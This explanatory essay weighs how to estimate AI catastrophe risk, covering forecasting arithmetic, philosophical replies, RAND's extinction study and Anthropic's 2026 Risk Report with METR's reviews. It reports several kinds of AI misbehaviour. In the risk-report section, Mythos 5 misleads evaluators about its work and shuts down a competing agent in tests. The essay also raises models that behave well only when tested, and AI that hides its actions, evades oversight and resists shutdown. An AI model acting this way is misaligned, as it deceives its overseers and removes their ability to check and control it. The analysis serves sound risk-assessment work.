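Many predicted disasters never came, and people who warn about AI have sometimes been wrong about particular systems. An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) explains why this may be weak evidence against later warnings. A patient wants to try 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. If the patient keeps raising the dose, a cautious doctor will keep giving warnings that turn out to be wrong, until a dose causes harm.

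The example works only if some dose is harmful, which is the point in dispute. Suppose the doctor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the drug is harmless at every dose, and that if it isn't, the first harmful dose is equally likely to be any of the ten planned.

| | Before the first dose | After five safe doses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that some planned dose is harmful | 50% | 33% |
| Chance that the next dose is the first harmful one | 5% | 6.7% |

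The failed warnings are evidence that the drug is safe, so the doctor should worry less about it overall. But the next dose is more dangerous than the first was, because fewer doses remain at which the harm could begin. Similarly, each new AI model that causes no catastrophe should lower a forecaster's estimate a little, and more if they had thought a catastrophe likely at that level of ability. Someone who never expected GPT-4 to be dangerous should barely change their estimate after it caused no catastrophe.

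People also prevented some predicted disasters by acting on the warnings. In 1987, for example, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. This is a case of the ban scenario succeeding, so a forecaster who counts it as a false alarm is mistakenly treating it as evidence that bans are unnecessary.

### Conflict is not the same as destruction

*Philosophy of AI* also published a reply, Rory Svarc's *Defending Alignment*, that puts the burden back on Cappelen and colleagues. Svarc considers only the scenario in which powerful AI exists and its goals keep it from destroying humanity. Cappelen and colleagues think 90% confidence in this scenario would be too high, but Svarc argues that their reasons don't show this.

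One of those reasons is that companies will build AI workers to pursue long-term goals that favour some people over others, which will bring AI into conflict with humans. Svarc points out that nation states also invest for the long term, favour their own citizens and come into serious conflict with other people. That isn't enough to show that a very powerful state would destroy humanity. Anyone who claimed that it would would have to give a mechanism, for example by describing the state's nuclear weapons and the psychology of whoever controlled them. Cappelen and colleagues don't explain how conflict with AI ends in destruction.

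Another reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that certain things, such as power, help with almost any goal. Svarc accepts this but thinks it proves little, because it leaves open how much power an AI would want and what it would give up to get it. A father needs some power to look after his children, but more power isn't always better for him. Cappelen and colleagues would have to defend a much stronger claim, that for a wide range of goals an AI's best option is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity. More capable AI might use more resources, but it might also have more complicated goals, including a wish to avoid violence or defer to people.

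Svarc also examines the evidence that training produces bad goals. Cappelen and colleagues cite work by Shah and colleagues on AI that learns the wrong goal from correct feedback. In one example, a model asks the user an unnecessary question before evaluating an expression. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to show the problem and say they give little information about how common it is.

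Svarc's criticism of these arguments succeeds, but it doesn't show that 90% is right, and Svarc doesn't say that it is. The cheating and deception that testers found in 2026 are more worrying than an unnecessary question, though they too are far from a wish to destroy humanity. Even complete agreement with Svarc wouldn't bring the alignment fan, one of the five invented forecasters, down to 1%. Raising that forecaster's figure for alignment from 50% to 90% lowers P(doom) from 21.6% to 4.3%, and reaching 1% would also require raising oversight from 40% to 86%.

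### Harm without a single culprit

Vredenburgh thinks Cappelen and colleagues have too narrow an idea of how the harm might happen. Their scenarios mostly involve somebody, or some AI, with the power to destroy humanity. Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction between sudden and accumulating risks, and compares accumulating risks to a financial crisis. Banks become more dependent on each other while their reserves shrink, nobody notices or corrects the loss of resilience, and then some event sets off a collapse. This can happen without any single bank manipulating the world economy. AI could have a similar effect if governments, armies and companies came to rely on connected AI systems without enough protection.

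This matters for the arithmetic because the four-layer formula treats success at any one layer as the end of the danger. A technical plateau would stop AI from becoming powerful enough to take over, but people could still fill their institutions with the AI they had. The forecaster who gives each layer a 68% chance of success gets a P(doom) of 1%. If ordinary AI carries a 2% risk of this kind of collapse in the plateau futures, that adds 0.68 × 2%, or about 1.4 percentage points, and more than doubles the total. The 2% is invented, and a collapse would have to be permanent to count, but a sceptic who relies on a plateau needs some estimate of this risk.

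Accumulating risk also weakens the hope that an accident will frighten governments into a ban. Before the financial system reached its tipping point, a bank short of cash could borrow from another, so small failures didn't lead to stricter rules. Vredenburgh recommends something like the stress tests that central banks now use, in which regulators work out how a bank would cope with a sudden shock.

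Careful reasoning by regulators may not produce a ban either. The precautionary principle is, roughly, that people should avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh argues that whether the principle rules out a policy depends on how many decisions a regulator considers together. If each of 1,000 new AI systems adds a 0.001% risk of catastrophe, a regulator who judges them one at a time will probably approve them all. A regulator who considers the total risk of about 1% might not, and the principle doesn't specify which approach is correct.

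Svarc wants a more concrete mechanism, and Vredenburgh describes one spread across thousands of decisions. A mechanism can be both, but a catastrophe that accumulates this way is harder to write as a story. A critic should ask which institutions fail, why they fail together and why people can't rebuild them.

### What high estimates have to explain

A person who puts the risk at 90% is giving all the survival scenarios together a probability of 10%. The table shows what different estimates imply if each of Cappelen and colleagues' four layers has the same chance of working, given that the earlier ones have failed.

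| P(doom) | Chance that each layer works |
|---|---|
| 1% | 68% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 33% (Alexander) | 24% |
| 90% | 2.6% |
| 99.99% (Yampolskiy) | 0.0025% |

Someone who puts the risk at 90% has to be almost sure that AI won't stall, that governments won't ban it, that its goals will be bad and that nobody will stop it. Spreading the remaining 10% unevenly across these layers doesn't help much, since no layer can have more than a 10% chance of working. Someone at 99.99% can allow at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that any ban, alignment method or scientific obstacle will prevent catastrophe. People at both ends of the table have to defend strong claims about the world. Estimates in the middle need less extreme inputs, though that doesn't make them correct.

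### RAND tries to describe extinction

In a 2025 study, researchers at the RAND Corporation tested the claim that killing everyone is too hard. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and a scenario had to end in the death of every human being, not just the collapse of society.

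| Threat | Could AI use it to cause extinction? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not, even with all of the more than 12,000 warheads | Survivors in places the explosions, fallout and cold would spare |
| Engineered pandemics | Plausible | Communities that cut themselves off |
| Ordinary climate change | No | People could move, even to the poles |
| Much stronger greenhouse gases | Possible | Making them on an industrial scale without being caught |

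Even a very deadly pandemic could fall short of this standard. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team concluded that extinction would be immensely difficult but possible to bring about, and that none of its scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would have to aim for extinction, control the physical systems involved, be able to hide its actions and persuade people to help, and be able to keep operating after society had collapsed.

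The study supports low estimates of extinction risk, because the researchers assumed AI had the motive and still found large obstacles. But the support is weaker than the study's hypothesis might suggest. Almost no scenario about the future could meet the standard set by the word "conclusively", and the team found two threats it couldn't rule out. Three people examining known dangers may also have missed something that a more capable mind would find.

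The four requirements might also become easier to meet. Today an AI would have to seize control of factories and learn to run them without people. If companies spend the next forty years automating their factories, power stations and supply chains, AI will gain that control and skill through ordinary business. A low estimate for 2100 that relies on these obstacles needs a reason to expect them to last.

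Existential catastrophe also includes outcomes other than extinction. The sceptics define a collapse as a population below one million for a million years, so 800,000 survivors would count only if humanity stayed below a million for that long. A takeover that kills nobody wouldn't need the fourth ability. Axios reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown, none of which requires killing the last isolated community.

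### Equal standards for a catastrophe scenario

A fair test asks the same things of both kinds of scenario.

| | A catastrophe scenario has to explain | A survival scenario has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Why people build AI this powerful, and roughly when | Why they don't, or what the AI is like if they do |
| Motive | Why AI, or somebody using it, would cause such harm, or how it happens without anyone intending it | Why this doesn't happen with any powerful system |
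| Means | Which physical systems or institutions are involved, and how AI comes to control or weaken them | What keeps those systems safe |
| Response | Why governments, companies and other AIs fail to stop it | Why they act in time |
| Ending | Why people never recover | Why the danger doesn't return before the deadline |
| Weight | How likely each step is, and what other routes exist | The same |

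Pessimists often object to the row on means. They argue that someone who plays chess against a grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it, and that people can't be expected to work out the plan of a much cleverer mind. This is reasonable, but it depends on knowing that the grandmaster is far better, that skill decides the result, and that the two players want opposite things. In chess, players' long records establish all this. A pessimist who leaves the means blank has to argue for the equivalent claims about AI, especially that intelligence would be enough to overcome the physical obstacles RAND found.

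The objection also helps sceptics. If pessimists may predict the result without knowing the steps that lead to it, sceptics may do the same when they predict that people will cope. Each side then needs a general reason for expecting its result, and the argument is about those reasons. Neither side can fairly demand a detailed scenario from the other while offering only a general reason of its own.

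### When a developer says the risk is low

The responsibility for supplying scenarios falls more clearly on an AI company that says its own systems are safe than on either side of an argument between private individuals. The company has made the claim and controls most of the evidence, and other people bear much of the risk if it is wrong.

An example is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the risk from the company's models, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, notes that the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" in the previous report to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* attributes the change to behaviour in controlled tests, where Mythos 5 misled evaluators about its work and shut down a competing agent.

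Anthropic's case for "low" has eight main claims, and most of them match a familiar way of surviving.

| Reason for safety | What Anthropic claims |
|---|---|
| AI isn't capable enough | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| Alignment | Known misalignment would probably do little harm, and severe misalignment that nobody has found, affecting everything a model does, is very unlikely |
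| Oversight | If misalignment did threaten a catastrophe, protections would probably limit the harm, though Anthropic is less sure of this for the pervasive, undiscovered kind |

Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four arguments, based on earlier models, deliberately hostile training experiments, the training of the new models and tests of their alignment. Each argument alone supports "unlikely" at most. Together they could justify "very unlikely", but only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. A model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could undermine more than one of the arguments. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models grow.

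METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

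The two organisations therefore accept the same rating for different reasons, which will matter when the models improve. For example, two hypothetical assessors might both put the risk from today's models at 0.1%.

| | Chance that the models could cause a catastrophe | Chance that they would, if they could | Risk now | Risk once models certainly could |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on weak capabilities | 0.2% | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |
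| Relies on alignment and oversight | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |

Nobody could tell these assessors apart by their present estimates. METR's explanation puts METR closer to the first row, though it gave no such numbers. The first assessor's estimate relies on a temporary technical plateau. It stays low only while the models stay weak, and good behaviour by weak models gives little reason to keep it low once they are stronger.

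### How soon the reason could expire

The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic brings the expiry date closer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts it at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If the July 2026 models were three years short of being dangerous at the old rate, they would be about 19 months short at the new one (13 to 24 months across the confidence interval), which means early 2028. The three years are a guess for illustration, and nobody knows the real distance.

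The acceleration may be less general than these figures suggest. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR cautioned that it may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, not to messier work. AI was also not yet making major contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. But METR found no bottleneck in computing power or data, and it thought Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration.

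Automated research is the part of the risk most directly tied to this speed. In August, Anthropic kept its rating for that risk at "low", but with less confidence than before, according to the blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

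Those models are no longer Anthropic's newest. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. A forecaster who relies on METR's October judgement to estimate today's risk needs to know how much more these two models can do.
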